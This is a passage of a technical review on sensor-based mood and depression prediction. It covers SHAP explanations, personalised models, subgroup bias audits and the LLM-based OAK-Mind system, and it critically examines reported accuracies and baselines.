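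Weak signals limit what these comparisons can show, because models that all perform close to a simple guess cannot differ much. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the simpler model did do worse: logistic regression was five percentage points less accurate than I-HOPE's network. Still, the evidence from phone and watch data suggests that a readable model loses little accuracy, and sometimes none. A developer who wants to use an opaque model should have to show what it gains on later records.

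An elastic net is also harder to interpret than it might seem. MONDY's models start from 130 features, many of them on a logarithmic scale. The researchers refitted the models as more data came in, so a clinician who had learned what the weights meant might find different weights a month later.

### Shapley values and correlated features

Whichever model a clinic uses, a patient may ask why tonight's score is high. SHAP, the usual tool for answering, divides the gap between that score and the average prediction among the model's features. It does this using Shapley values, a method from game theory for giving each player a fair share of what several players earned together.

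Suppose a model predicts 5 on average and 10 for a day the patient spent entirely at home after a short night. It would predict 7 given only the short night and 6 given only the day at home. How much each feature adds to the prediction depends on which one is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Short night adds | Day at home adds |
|---|---|---|
| Short night first | 7 − 5 = 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
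| Day at home first | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Shapley value (average) | 3 | 2 |

The two values add up to the gap of 5. With 130 features there are far too many orders to go through, so programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the averages from a sample.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so Kernel SHAP estimates what the model would predict from the short night alone by filling in the time at home with values from other days. This is reasonable if the features vary independently, but many sensor features do not. Filling in step counts and active minutes separately could create a day with 15,000 steps and five active minutes. The training data would contain no such day, so the model's prediction for it may be meaningless, but it still affects the explanation.

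Correlated features are a problem even for a linear model. Suppose a patient's step count, *a*, and active minutes, *b*, are always equal when measured as standardised differences from the patient's average. The three models in the table then give identical predictions on every real day, but their explanations differ on a day when both features are 1.

| Model | Prediction | SHAP value for steps | SHAP value for active minutes |
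|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 2*a* | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 − *a* − *b* | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 + 3*a* − 5*b* | 3 | +3 | −5 |

Each explanation accurately describes its formula, but a clinician who saw the last one might conclude that walking more had made the patient's score worse. Small chance variations in the training data can determine which of these formulas training produces.

One partial remedy is to merge correlated features, as Phanord and colleagues did when they reduced 34 features to 21. Averaging SHAP values creates a different problem, because positive and negative values largely cancel out. Phanord and colleagues found that a feature's average SHAP value across students was close to zero, and they took this as a sign that the feature raised the prediction for some students and lowered it for others. But the average would also be about zero if more sleep lowered predicted sadness for every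 student, since short nights would have positive values and long nights negative ones.

Jean and colleagues add that SHAP does not account for how certain a prediction is. Its breakdown of a near-guess therefore looks as precise as its breakdown of a well-supported estimate. They point to methods that report the uncertainty of both the prediction and each feature's contribution.

### From single features to groups

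The MONDY study had planned to use Kernel SHAP but dropped it, mainly because it assumes features are independent. The study used permutation importance instead, shuffling all the features in a group together. If this raises the error from 2.0 to 2.3 points, the group's relative importance is 15%. In the example above, shuffling steps and active minutes together would affect all three models equally.

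They shuffled in seven-day blocks because a person's sleep and activity on one day tend to resemble those of the day before. An ordinary shuffle would break up these patterns and create sequences that rarely occur in real weeks.

Grouping probably matters more here than the choice of permutation over SHAP, because adding the SHAP values for steps and active minutes would also give −2 for all three models. Patients may also want the detail that SHAP values provide, since each value applies to one evening and has a direction. Group importance is averaged over many evenings and has no direction, so a clinician could use it to see that a patient's model relied on activity, but not to explain tonight's score or see whether more activity raised or lowered it.

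Shuffling also misses slow changes. If a test period runs from day 200 to day 230, the shuffled values for elapsed time still lie between 200 and 230, so any correction the model makes for a long-term shift in mood stays almost the same. The calendar may therefore account for more of the gain over predicting the patient's average than its measured importance suggests.

### What each patient's model relied on

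The important feature groups differed widely between patients. In the elastic nets, app use was especially important for G, and heart rate variability was more important for C and I than for others. Voice features contributed for A, C, G and J. The regularity of a patient's activity was among the more influential measures for everyone except K. The forests relied heavily on app use and activity for all eight patients whose predictions they improved, and on sleep for F, G, J and O. For K and O, the forests also used several groups that had added little to the elastic nets, which is consistent with the forests' larger error reductions for those two patients.

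Some of this variety is probably noise. When shuffling a group improved the predictions, the researchers counted its importance as zero. Leimhofer describes such cases as rare, but under this rule even a useless group can get a slightly positive score.

The models also received flags for low sensor coverage, consecutive days without data and missing voice recordings, and these flags contributed noticeably for patients A, C, G and K. A person who feels worse may stop charging the watch or ignore the app's questions. But gaps also occur when a charger breaks or a patient doesn't want to be monitored for a weekend. If the model has learned to associate gaps with feeling worse, these gaps could also raise the patient's score. Patients should know this before they agree to use such a system.

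The study may also have missed the most revealing gaps in the data, because the researchers had to discard every day without an evening rating, along with the four patients who gave the fewest ratings. If patients skipped the rating on their worst evenings, the models were neither trained nor tested on those days.

### Why other personalised studies report more

Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, report far stronger results, with an R² of at least 80% for predictions up to three weeks ahead. They followed 183 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, for up to 40 weeks. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety and were receiving online support or in-person treatment. They fitted an elastic net to the first 70% of each student's record and tested it on the rest.

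The time-ordered split is sound, but the target scores were unusually smooth. A typical student completed 13 questionnaires, about ten days apart, each scored from 0 to 100. The researchers drew a smooth curve through each student's scores and judged the predictions against it. The curve removes short-term ups and downs, which are the hardest part to predict. It also has no sudden jumps, so its value in the first test week must be close to its value at the end of the training period. With the smoothest curves, R² was 66% over the whole test period. When the researchers instead carried each score forward until the next questionnaire, R² fell to 37%.

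Their R² is also a different measure from MONDY's. It is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which ignores errors in the overall level. If the true scores are 40, 50 and 60 and a model predicts 70, 75 and 80, the squared correlation is 100%, although the predictions are wrong by 25 points on average. The R² used in MONDY would be −8.6. The real predictions were much closer, with typical errors of 16% to 23%. But the researchers also calculated R² across all students together, so a model's R² rose if it correctly predicted that one student was usually more depressed than another. These differences between students made up 42% of the variation in scores.

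"Three weeks ahead" means three weeks after the last questionnaire in the training data. The model used phone data from the same days as the scores it predicted, so it could not have warned anyone three weeks in advance.

The baseline was weak too. Balliu and colleagues predicted each student's future scores from the student's earlier level and trend over time. This baseline had a median error of 40% to 41%, compared with 13% to 19% for the separate models and 20% to 23% for a single shared model that was not given the student's identity. A baseline built on a student's own history should not do so much worse than the shared model. The baseline probably extended early trends too far, for example by predicting that a student who improved quickly at the start of treatment would keep improving.

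A better comparison is the shared model with a personal starting level for each student, which had an error of 15% to 20%. Separate models reduced this error by only one or two percentage points. Balliu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the advantage of personalised models comes from knowing each student's usual level.

| Study | Scores to predict | Baseline | Result for personalised models |
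|---|---|---|---|
| Leimhofer | Actual rating each evening | Average of the training days | Median gain of 0.12 or 0.25 points out of 20, among patients with a reliable gain |
| Balliu and colleagues | Values filled in between questionnaires | Earlier level and trend | Error of 13–19%, against 40–41% |
| Hammelrath and colleagues | Actual ratings, eight a day | Average of the training days | Error of 0.596, against 0.600 |
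| Phanord and colleagues | Actual rating each day | Average of the training days | No gain within the separate test rounds |

The smaller gains all come from studies that predicted actual ratings and compared the models with a plain average. Those two choices would produce a gap even if the underlying signal were the same, though differences in patients, sensors and length of follow-up could also explain part of it.

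Timmons, Tutul and colleagues (2025), in *Developing personalized algorithms for sensing mental health symptoms in daily life*, also found that personalised models did better than general ones. They collected about 14 million data points from 35 families over 60 days, but anyone's symptoms can change only a limited number of times in that period. The comparison is also an easy test, because a personalised model can beat a general one just by learning each person's usual symptom levels. Timmons and colleagues call the findings preliminary and ask for larger samples.

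Researchers hoped that personalisation would improve weak models before any of these studies were done. *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning* describes an early two-month study of 32 people by LiKamWa and colleagues, in which personalised models raised accuracy from 66% to 93%. How much of that rise came from behaviour depends on how steady each person's mood was.

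### The case for separate models

The same behaviour can mean opposite things in different people, which is the strongest argument for separate models. In the study by Balliu and colleagues, one student had higher depression scores when dividing time more evenly between places (a correlation of 0.40), while another had lower scores (−0.59). Across all the students together, no feature had a correlation above 0.07. A shared model with one weight per feature would average these differences out. Some of the individual correlations could be coincidences, though, because two things that change slowly over a few months often appear related.

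Some patterns seem to be shared across people, since the models in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* beat chance on most questions for people whose data were not used to train them. Models for groups of similar patients would be a compromise between one model per patient and one model for everyone. Lampe, Collins and Lee (2026) sorted 297 people with depression into two or three profiles, using 90 days of data, in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*. One large group had moderate, fairly stable values on every measure. The others slept less, had lower heart rate variability and had less social contact. People with the same profile may still differ in how their behaviour changes when their mood does, so a developer would have to test whether group models predict better.

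The evidence so far is much stronger for learning each person's usual level than for learning separate weights for each person. A service could start with a shared model and each patient's usual level, then add personal weights only for patients whose later ratings show a benefit.

### How much personal data a model needs

A personal average needs very little data. Hammelrath and colleagues set aside 24 patients as new users. Predicting the other patients' average for each of them gave an error of 0.874. Predicting each new patient's own average, based on the first 80% of their ratings (about 11 days), reduced the error to 0.682. A neural network that adapted to the same ratings had an error of 0.693, slightly worse than the personal average. Without any ratings from the new patients, none of the sensor models did much better than predicting the overall average, a difficulty known as the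 cold-start problem.

Learning how one person's behaviour relates to their mood takes much longer, and nobody has established how long. MONDY required 90 valid ratings, and four of its 15 patients did not provide that many, even though they could take part for up to a year. In Berlin, 123 of the 403 patients who began answered too few prompts, although they only had to answer them for two weeks. The people with too little data for a personal model may include the most unwell.

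*Applying AI in the Context of the Association Between Device-Based Assessment* describes a study of stress by Rozet and colleagues in which separate models for each person did better at first, but a shared model did better as data accumulated. The shared model may have improved more because it could learn from every new participant, while each separate model could learn only from its own user.

Fine-tuning a shared model may require less data per person, but the best figures come from predicting behaviour instead of mood. In *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026) forecast people's steps, screen time and sleep up to eight days ahead. With about 84 days of data per person, fine-tuning cut errors by 16% to 60%. With only about 22 hourly records per person, it made the longer forecasts up to 40%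 worse, because the models fitted noise. The researchers recommend at least one to two weeks of personal data. However, they describe fine-tuning on each test user's data and don't mention holding back that user's later records for testing, so the models may have partly memorised the answers.

### When habits change

Even a well-fitted personal model can go out of date. Suppose a patient used to stay at home mainly on bad days, and the model has learned to raise her score when she stays in. She then takes a job she can do from home. She feels better, but the model now gives her a high score every weekday. Researchers call this concept drift, where the same behaviour no longer means what it did in the training data. New medication, a move or the end of term could have a similar effect.

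Adding new data adapts a model to a changed routine only slowly. In MONDY the training period kept growing, so old days never dropped out. If the patient had 200 days of data before she changed jobs, then after a month in the new job only 30 of 230 training days, or 13%, would reflect her new routine. A model trained on just the latest 60 days would adapt faster, because half its data would come from the new job, but it would have less data to learn from and might no longer include an earlier severe episode.

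Balliu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for students whose typical depression score had shifted between the training and test periods. Yet phone data improved predictions over the baseline most for students whose scores varied the most. The patients who could benefit most from monitoring may therefore also need their models checked most often.

Those checks depend on the patient. Sensors can show that a routine has changed, but only a new rating or a conversation can show whether mood has changed too. MONDY's patients supplied a rating every evening, so the researchers could refit the models and measure their errors. If a patient stopped answering because the watch was meant to replace the ratings, the clinic would have no way of knowing that the model had gone wrong. A brief questionnaire every week or two would be far less work than a nightly one, and the clinic could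 suspend the automated score whenever it disagreed with the questionnaire for several weeks.

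## Depression models tested across populations and social groups

A new patient has no history for a personal model to learn from, so the first estimates have to come from a model trained on other people. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a model works for people of different ages, incomes and jobs. The data came from 650 American adults between 2019 and 2021. For 16 weeks, an app on each person's Android phone logged location and screen unlocks. In six of those weeks, the person also filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. A score of 10 or more counted as depression, and 46% of scores were that high because the study had deliberately recruited people with symptoms.

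The best model was a random forest that used two weeks of data on location, phone use and estimated sleep. Its AUC was 0.55 on people who were not in its training data, barely better than guessing. NIMH's *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, a summary from the US agency that funded the research, calls the model "only moderately accurate", which overstates its accuracy.

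### Ranking errors between groups

To look for bias, Adler and colleagues paired the depressed members of one group with healthier people from outside it and counted how often the model gave the depressed person the higher risk.

| Depressed people in this group | Ranked above healthier people outside it |
|---|---|
| Employed | 43% of pairs |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 45% |
| Insured | 47% |
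| White | 49% |
| Aged 18–25 | 50% |
| Male | 52% |
| Family income under $20,000 | 60% |
| Aged 65–74 | 67% |

Employed people with depression ranked below healthier people from other groups in predicted risk in 57% of pairs. Healthier unemployed people were correctly ranked below depressed people from other groups in only 38% of pairs, and healthier people with family incomes under $20,000 in only 42%. A clinic that phoned the highest scorers first would often call healthier unemployed people before depressed employed people.

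The model also ranked people no better than chance within some of the groups. Its AUC was 0.46 among both unemployed people and those with the lowest incomes, and 0.45 among the uninsured.

The shifts in predicted risk behind these errors were small. After the researchers accounted for age, income and the other attributes, healthier unemployed people had an average predicted risk about 0.03 higher than healthier employed people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift this small can change how people rank by risk only because the model barely separated depressed people from healthy people.

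### The same behaviour with different meanings

Adler and colleagues then looked at how each behaviour related to depression within each group, and found that several relationships changed direction between groups. The numbers in brackets are standardised regression coefficients, and a negative one means that more of the behaviour went with less depression.

| Behaviour | Less depression | More depression |
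|---|---|---|
| More phone use from 6 a.m. to noon | Aged 18–25 (−0.77) | Aged 65–74 (+0.60) |
| More regular daily movement | Employed (−0.16) | On disability (+0.44) |
| Time spread more evenly over places | Family income $60,000–99,999 (−0.34) | Family income under $20,000 (+0.35) |
| More time travelling | Insured (−0.15) | Uninsured (+0.32) |

The model had learned only the pattern in the middle column, so it treated travel as a sign of less depression for everyone, including people for whom travel was associated with more depression. Adler and colleagues suggest that poor people may be travelling to benefits offices, or to jobs with a high risk of infection during the pandemic, and that young people use their phones more for fun and friends, while older people use them more for necessary tasks. They did not test these explanations. Some reversals may also be due to chance, since the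 researchers compared many behaviours across more than 20 groups, and only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74.

Groups can also differ in their usual level of a behaviour, even when the behaviour means the same thing in each group. In an invented example, a model flags anyone who spends more than 17 hours a day at home, and a clinic applies it to six office workers and six retired people.

| Group | Hours at home, not depressed | Hours at home, depressed | Result |
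|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 12, 13, 13, 14 | 15, 16 | No flags, so the model misses both cases |
| Retired people | 18, 19, 19, 20 | 21, 22 | Six flags, four of them false alarms |

Within each group, the depressed people spend the most time at home, so the AUC is 1. When the groups are combined, it falls to 0.75 because every depressed worker spends less time at home than every healthy retired person. No single threshold separates all the depressed people from all the healthy ones. At 14.5 hours, the model finds all four depressed people but also flags the four healthy retired people. Raising the threshold to 20.5 hours removes these false alarms, but the model then misses both depressed workers.

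A threshold of one hour above each group's own average would classify all 12 people correctly. It would not work for a third group in which depressed people spent less time at home than the others, because the model would need the opposite rule for that group.

### Tests on new years and new campuses

The GLOBEM data can be used to test transfer without changing the university, the season or the sensors. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed 497 students at one American university, collecting data for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year, giving 705 student-years of data. The researchers tested how well 18 algorithms could identify students with at least mild depressive symptoms. Nine algorithms came from earlier depression studies, and most of the rest were general methods for improving models' performance on unfamiliar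 data. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five of the 18; guessing would score 50%.

| Algorithm | Later weeks, same students | A year left out of training | Same students, different year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules about daily behaviour | 69.1% | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| Boosted trees using trends in behaviour | 64.9% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Reorder, a neural network that also learns to put shuffled days back in order | 62.6% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
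| Predictions based on students with similar behaviour | 60.0% | 50.2% | 54.4% |
| Logistic regression on location and screen use | 55.7% | 53.6% | 56.5% |

The interpretable algorithm performed best on later weeks of data from students in its training set, but no better than chance on data from a new year. Readable rules can be as specific to one group of students as a neural network's weights.

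Part of the drop probably occurs because a model can no longer recognise students and repeat their usual scores. Xu and colleagues trained a small random forest to identify which of the 705 student-years a day of data came from. Trained on 50 days from each, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 0.14% for guessing. The data also differed between years. Students' daily steps fell by nearly half after the March 2020 lockdown, and another random forest could identify which year a day came from with 91% accuracy.

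The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because models also performed poorly in an earlier test that used only data from 2018 and 2019. In *GLOBEM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues combined four datasets from two universities and held out each in turn for testing. The best existing method reached an AUC of 0.54. They also rebuilt nine published depression algorithms and tested each within a single dataset, where the results averaged about 19 percentage points below the published figures. They concluded that differences between individuals reduced performance more than the passage of time did.

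### From 57 students to 5,262 app users

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to two samples. Both groups used MindDoc, a mood-tracking app, for two weeks, and the researchers calculated 170 features from their location data. The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students at one university but 0.57 among 5,262 users across the United States. In the larger sample, age, gender and other demographic data alone gave an AUC of 0.59, and combining them with the location data gave 0.60.

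Location data may predict depression well among people who lead similar lives. Müller and colleagues tested this by training separate models for groups such as women aged 16 to 25, with at least 50 people in each. The average AUC was 0.52, and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by movement patterns did not help either. The researchers suggest that students at one university share rules and routines that people in a broad demographic group do not.

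But the GLOBEM students also shared a university, and the algorithm based on location and screen use was right only 55.7% of the time even on students in its training data. It seems more likely that the AUC of 0.82 is partly luck. With 170 features and 57 people, a model can easily find patterns that would not appear in another 57 people. Each test set had only 11 or 12 students, and adding demographic facts and step counts lowered the AUC to 0.72. If luck did raise the AUC to 0.82, performance did not really collapse between the two samples, because it was never that high.

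### Tests since the audit

The Dutch study *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* (Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) has better measures of illness than most, because it included clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. It used the Behapp tracking app to compare 109 adults who had a recent diagnosis or clear symptoms of depression or anxiety with 108 who had neither. Of 46 behavioural markers, only the number of journeys was consistently useful, and people who made fewer journeys were more likely to have symptoms. A random forest using this marker had a median AUC of 0.60, whether or not it also used age, sex and education. With only those three demographic variables, the AUC was 0.51.

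Even this modest gain is uncertain. The researchers kept only the journey marker after seeing how earlier versions performed on the test data, and they warn that this may have inflated the results. The differences between models were not statistically significant. Each test set had about 43 people, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed at least 122 to show convincingly that a model this weak beats chance.

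The marker also depends on where people live, a difference that age, sex and education do not capture. The app counts a journey only if it lasts at least 30 minutes, so a ten-minute walk to work is not counted, while a train commute of 40 minutes each way adds two journeys a day.

Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, report a much higher AUC of 0.82, using Garmin watch data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 outpatients in Germany. However, 86% of the outpatients were above the cut-off for depression, compared with 25% of the students. A model given only each person's site had an AUC of 0.78 and the same accuracy as the watch model, 79%. Much of the watch model's performance could therefore come from distinguishing patients from students, who differ in age, daily schedule and the season in which they wore the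 watch. Combining site and watch data raised the AUC to 0.85, so the watch data may add some information beyond site. The researchers could not test whether the model transfers between sites by training on one and testing on the other, because too few of the outpatients were below the cut-off.

Errors can also differ by group even when a model does reasonably well overall. In *Biased Bots*, Timmons, Feng and colleagues (2024) used phone and wearable data to detect stress in 212 young adults, who rated their stress every hour for a day. The model was less accurate for women than for men, and it overestimated how often Hispanic women were stressed.

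### What the proposed remedies can repair

Adler and colleagues recommend models for narrower populations. In principle this can correct both kinds of error, because a model trained only on retired people would learn their usual time at home and what a change in it means. But a narrower model still can't predict well from data with hardly any signal, which is probably why the separate models in the study by Müller and colleagues did so badly. That study had no data on sleep or phone use, so narrower models that include them might do better. Research by Meegahapola and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues describe in *PULSE*, offers some support for this. Its mood predictions were weak across countries but much stronger after personalisation within a country. Because that approach both personalised the models and limited them to one country, the gain may come more from the personal data than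 from the country.

Developers could instead keep one model and give it each person's age, income and job. A flexible model could then link travel to lower depression risk for some people and higher risk for others. Müller and colleagues tried this with demographic data, but their flexible models did no better than logistic regression. The approach also has a drawback for patients, because if most of the accuracy comes from demographic data, two people with identical behaviour get different scores based on the groups they belong to.

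Personalised models avoid having to choose groups, but they cannot help at a first appointment. They also have to beat the simple guess of repeating each person's first PHQ-8 result. Adler and colleagues raised their model's AUC from 0.55 to 0.68 with personalisation, but that guess scored above 0.80.

Reporting results by subgroup does not fix a model by itself, but it can help a clinic decide when not to use one. Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Unseen*, reviewed nine papers behind the GLOBEM depression algorithms and found none that had set criteria for judging harm to particular groups. Subgroup results also depend on the measure used. Müller and colleagues found no minority group for which their model was consistently less accurate, although results for rural users were often low. But they calculated the AUC within each group, and in the example of the workers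 and retired people the AUC is perfect for both groups, so their result does not rule out the errors between groups that Adler and colleagues found.

A model's performance is also hard to estimate in small groups. If a model finds seven of the ten depressed people in a group, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Adler and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 15 participants, which excluded everyone over 74.

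Bias correction changes the model or its thresholds to even out errors across groups. Separate thresholds would solve the problem of the workers and the retired people, but everyone belongs to several groups at once. Zhang and colleagues found gaps between groups in all eight algorithms they tested. They then added first-generation college status as an input to the algorithm with readable rules. The gap for first-generation students was no longer statistically significant, but fairness by gender and sexual orientation appeared to get worse.

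Equal error rates are also a poor goal for a weak model. A program that flagged 70% of people at random would find about 70% of the depressed people in every group. It would be fair by that measure, but its flags would not help identify who is depressed.

The most practical proposal is what Adler and colleagues call "silent mode". A clinic runs the model on its own patients without acting on the scores, then compares the scores with results from questionnaires or interviews. This tests the model on the people it would affect, but doesn't repair it. The clinic would probably need more than 100 patients to test a model as weak as the one from Behapp, and more to check each group.

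### Whether explanations expose these errors

An explanation can describe a model accurately without revealing that the model is wrong for some groups. Adler and colleagues used SHAP on their own model, and it correctly showed that more morning phone use lowered the predicted risk. They discovered that this was wrong for older people only by comparing it with the PHQ-8 scores of each age group, a comparison clinicians don't have. For a 70-year-old who rarely uses a phone before noon, the screen might list "low morning phone use" as a reason for concern, which sounds sensible even though low morning use went with less depression at that age in the audit data.

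Lists of important features can mislead in the same way. In the study by Hehlmann and colleagues, the three most influential features were variation in sleep, lowest waking heart rate and highest daily step count, but the last two hardly differed between depressed and other participants (60.4 against 61.3 beats per minute, and 12,422 against 12,968 steps). They may have mattered only in combination with other features, or because they helped to separate the two sites. When the researchers controlled for bedtime, both dropped out of the top three.

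A clinician who knows the patient can still catch some mistakes. If the model flags a patient for "few journeys" and the patient has just broken a leg, the clinician can discount the score. This works only for people the model flags. A depressed office worker with a low score triggers no alert, so nobody reads the explanation.

Next to a patient's score, a developer could state how many similar people were in the test data and what share of the depressed ones the model missed. This would be more useful here than another explanation of how the score was calculated. For a 70-year-old, the number of similar people in the Adler audit would be 22.

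## OAK-Mind and other language models that explain their predictions in words

A written explanation is easier to discuss with a patient than a list of SHAP values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such an explanation with every prediction. *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features* (2024) seems to be the first attempt to use them on phone data. It estimated the general wellbeing of university students. Ji and colleagues' system, OAK-Mind, writes an explanation at every stage between the sensor data and the prediction, so a clinician can in principle see at which stage an error occurred.

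OAK-Mind also works without training data from other people or months of ratings from the patient. The patient only has to answer the depression or anxiety items of the PHQ-4 once. OAK-Mind compares sensor data from the two weeks before that questionnaire with data from a later two-week period, and predicts whether the score has improved, stayed the same or worsened.

### Six prompts to one language model

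OAK-Mind sends six prompts to the same language model, which was GPT-5.4 in the main test. Ji and colleagues call each prompt an agent because it assigns the model a separate role.

1. Four agents cover sleep, physical activity, mobility and phone use. Each receives both fortnights as lists of daily numbers, along with a sentence or two of background knowledge. It describes in four to eight sentences what has changed, and ends with a cautious judgement.
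2. A synthesis agent receives the four accounts and the earlier questionnaire score. It writes six to eight sentences and concludes that the person has likely improved, stayed stable or worsened.
3. A rating agent receives the synthesis and the person's earlier answers to the two questionnaire items. It considers what the changes imply for each item, then gives the verdict and a short rationale.

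The background knowledge comes from published research. Ji and colleagues found 73,225 records. They used one language model to screen the records for relevance and another to extract about 3.1 million relationships, such as one thing predicting another. They kept the relationships that linked a behaviour to depression or anxiety and condensed them into a few sentences. The sleep agent for depression, for example, receives the advice that improvement often appears as fewer extreme nights or more predictable timing, even if sleep is still far from ideal.

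### One student's data

Ji and colleagues print everything that OAK-Mind wrote about one GLOBEM participant. The table condenses the first four accounts.

| Agent | Earlier fortnight | Later fortnight | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Several very short nights, erratic bedtimes, many nights without data | Fewer extreme nights and more regular waking, but sleep still often short | Modest improvement |
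| Activity | Long stationary periods, much time at home, gaps in the data | Steps every day and more outings, though step counts not consistently higher | Mild improvement |
| Mobility | Large swings between active and housebound days | Steadier movement, with several days still mostly at home | Mild improvement |
| Phone use | Few unlocks on some days, gaps in the data | Unlocks every day, longer use at home, more outgoing calls | Partial re-engagement |

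The synthesis agent reported that short sleep and time at home persisted, but concluded "likely improved" because several kinds of behaviour pointed to improvement. The rating agent reached the same conclusion, explaining that steadier routines suggested less hopelessness, and that going out and using the phone more suggested greater interest in things.

This reads well, but some of the evidence is doubtful. The activity account and the synthesis both count fewer gaps in the data as a good sign, although the student may just have started charging the watch more regularly. The four judgements are also not independent, because the agents could see features from outside their own areas. The activity account also covers sleep and the mobility account also covers steps, so when all four agree, their agreement may be based on the same few facts.

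One detail in the phone account may even suggest the opposite. In the later fortnight, the student's first unlock after midnight came much earlier, which is interpreted in the account as engaging with the phone sooner. But if the first unlock moves from 8 a.m. to 12.20 a.m., the student has probably been awake in the middle of the night. OAK-Mind's background knowledge for anxiety lists night-time phone use as a bad sign.

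The last step is also less structured than Ji and colleagues describe. They write that the rating agent estimates a new score for each of the two questionnaire items, adds the scores and compares the total with the earlier one. In the prompt they print for this case, they ask for an overall judgement instead, and the output contains no item scores.

### Results for 164 students

For the test, Ji and colleagues took one pair of questionnaires, the earliest and latest eligible ones, from each of 124 GLOBEM students and 40 students in the College Experience Study. They compared OAK-Mind with five supervised models trained on pairs from other students (290 for GLOBEM and 93 for the College Experience Study), so no student was in both the training and test sets. The simplest baseline always predicted "stable", the most common answer in the training data.

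| Task | Always "stable" | Best supervised model | OAK-Mind | OAK-Mind's extra correct answers over always "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.56 | About 14 of 124 |
| Depression, College Experience | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 | About 5 of 40 |
| Anxiety, GLOBEM | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | About 4 of 124 |
| Anxiety, College Experience | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.48 | About 5 of 40 |

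With only 40 students, an accuracy of 52% means about 21 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between 37% and 67%. That range includes the 40% accuracy from always answering "stable". OAK-Mind's lead over the best supervised model on these students is less than two correct answers for depression and less than one for anxiety. Ji and colleagues averaged the results of five runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the language model's output but not the uncertainty from having so few students. The GLOBEM result for depression is the least uncertain of the four, with a plausible range of about 47% to 64%.

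The supervised models were weak baselines. For depression in GLOBEM, four of the five did worse than always answering "stable", probably because they had only a few hundred pairs to learn from, each with dozens of features. OAK-Mind is meant for settings with little labelled data, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that a language model would beat a supervised model with plenty of data.

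A stronger baseline would use only the earlier score. A student who scored 0 cannot improve, and many students with high scores will drift back towards their usual level. The invented figures below show how well such a baseline could predict.

| Earlier score | Improved | Stable | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (40 students) | 0 | 28 | 12 |
| 1–2 (35 students) | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| 3–6 (25 students) | 16 | 5 | 4 |

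Always answering "stable" would be right for 46 of these 100 students. Answering "improved" for everyone with an earlier score of 3 or more, and "stable" for the rest, would be right for 57. This second rule needs no phone or watch data, but it would miss all 26 students who got worse. Ji and colleagues did not test a rule of this kind.

The OAK-Mind paper also doesn't report how often the model recognised each of the three answers. For depression in GLOBEM, its macro-F1 was 0.46, well below its balanced accuracy of 0.57, which suggests that it did much worse on one answer than on the others. "Worsened" is a likely candidate, because the printed prompts for depression repeatedly tell the model to treat partial easing as improvement but never tell it to treat slight deterioration as worsening. The background knowledge for depression likewise describes only what getting better looks like. A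 weakness on "worsened" would matter because a clinic would mostly want such a system to find people who are getting worse.

### What each part contributes

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Version | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
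| Full system | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| No background knowledge | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One agent for all behaviour | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No rating agent | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Rating agent only | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| One plain prompt | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The research literature contributed little. Removing it reduced the number of correct answers by one to four per task, though macro-F1 for depression in GLOBEM rose slightly. Dividing the work among several agents helped more on three of the four tasks.

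The plain prompt gave the language model the same sensor data and earlier score and asked directly for an answer. On three of the four tasks, the model's results on every measure match those of always answering "stable", so it almost certainly gave that answer every time. Ji and colleagues also report that, with other language models, OAK-Mind's design raised balanced accuracy for depression by up to 73.8% over a plain prompt. If the plain prompt scored 0.33, as always giving the same answer would, a rise of that size would reach only 0.57.

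The rating agent on its own did no better than 0.46, even though it also received the earlier score. The earlier score therefore can't explain all of OAK-Mind's advantage, unless the written accounts helped the model use it.

### Whether the rationale is faithful

A rationale can be plausible to a reader without being faithful. Ji and colleagues measured only how often the verdicts were right, not whether the rationales were plausible or faithful. They say the accuracy and faithfulness of the rationales still need study.

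OAK-Mind's design has one advantage over post hoc explanation. The rating agent never sees the sensor data, so the data can affect the verdict only through the text of the synthesis. A clinician could delete the sentence about sleep, run the last step again and see whether the verdict changed.

The final rationale, by contrast, cannot have led to the verdict, because language models produce text in order and the verdict comes first. In the example above, the rating agent wrote "-1", its code for "improved", before it gave its reasons. The basis for the verdict lies in the earlier accounts or in the model's internal calculations.

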